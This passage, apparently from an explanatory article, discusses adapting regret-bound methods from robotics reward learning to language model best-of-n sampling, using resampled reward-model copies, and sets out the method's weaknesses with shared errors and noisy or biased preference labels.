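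For best-of-n, a developer could estimate regret without training any policies by training many copies of the reward model on resampled labels, drawing 16 answers to each test prompt and scoring them all with every copy. If a copy is treated as the true reward, the regret on a prompt is that copy's highest score minus its score for the answer that the main reward model chose. Averaging over the prompts gives one regret per copy, and with at least 59 copies, the largest would serve as a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile. Neither robotics paper tries this. Training 59 reward models is still a lot of work, but far less than training 1,000 policies.

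It is harder to ensure that the sampled reward functions include one close to the true reward. The robots' rewards were weighted sums of a few known features, such as the type of terrain, so a demonstration in one place gave information about every similar place. A language model's reward depends on features that nobody can list. As with ensembles, copies of a reward model may share a mistake, and the bound would then be too low.

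The rule also depends on an assumption about how reliable people are. When Brown and Niekum replaced 20% of the demonstrated actions with random ones but assumed a near-perfect demonstrator in the calculation, the bound was often lower than the true regret. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, the robot stopped too early less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Preference labels can easily be noisier than that, and the rule can't detect a bias that the labellers share.
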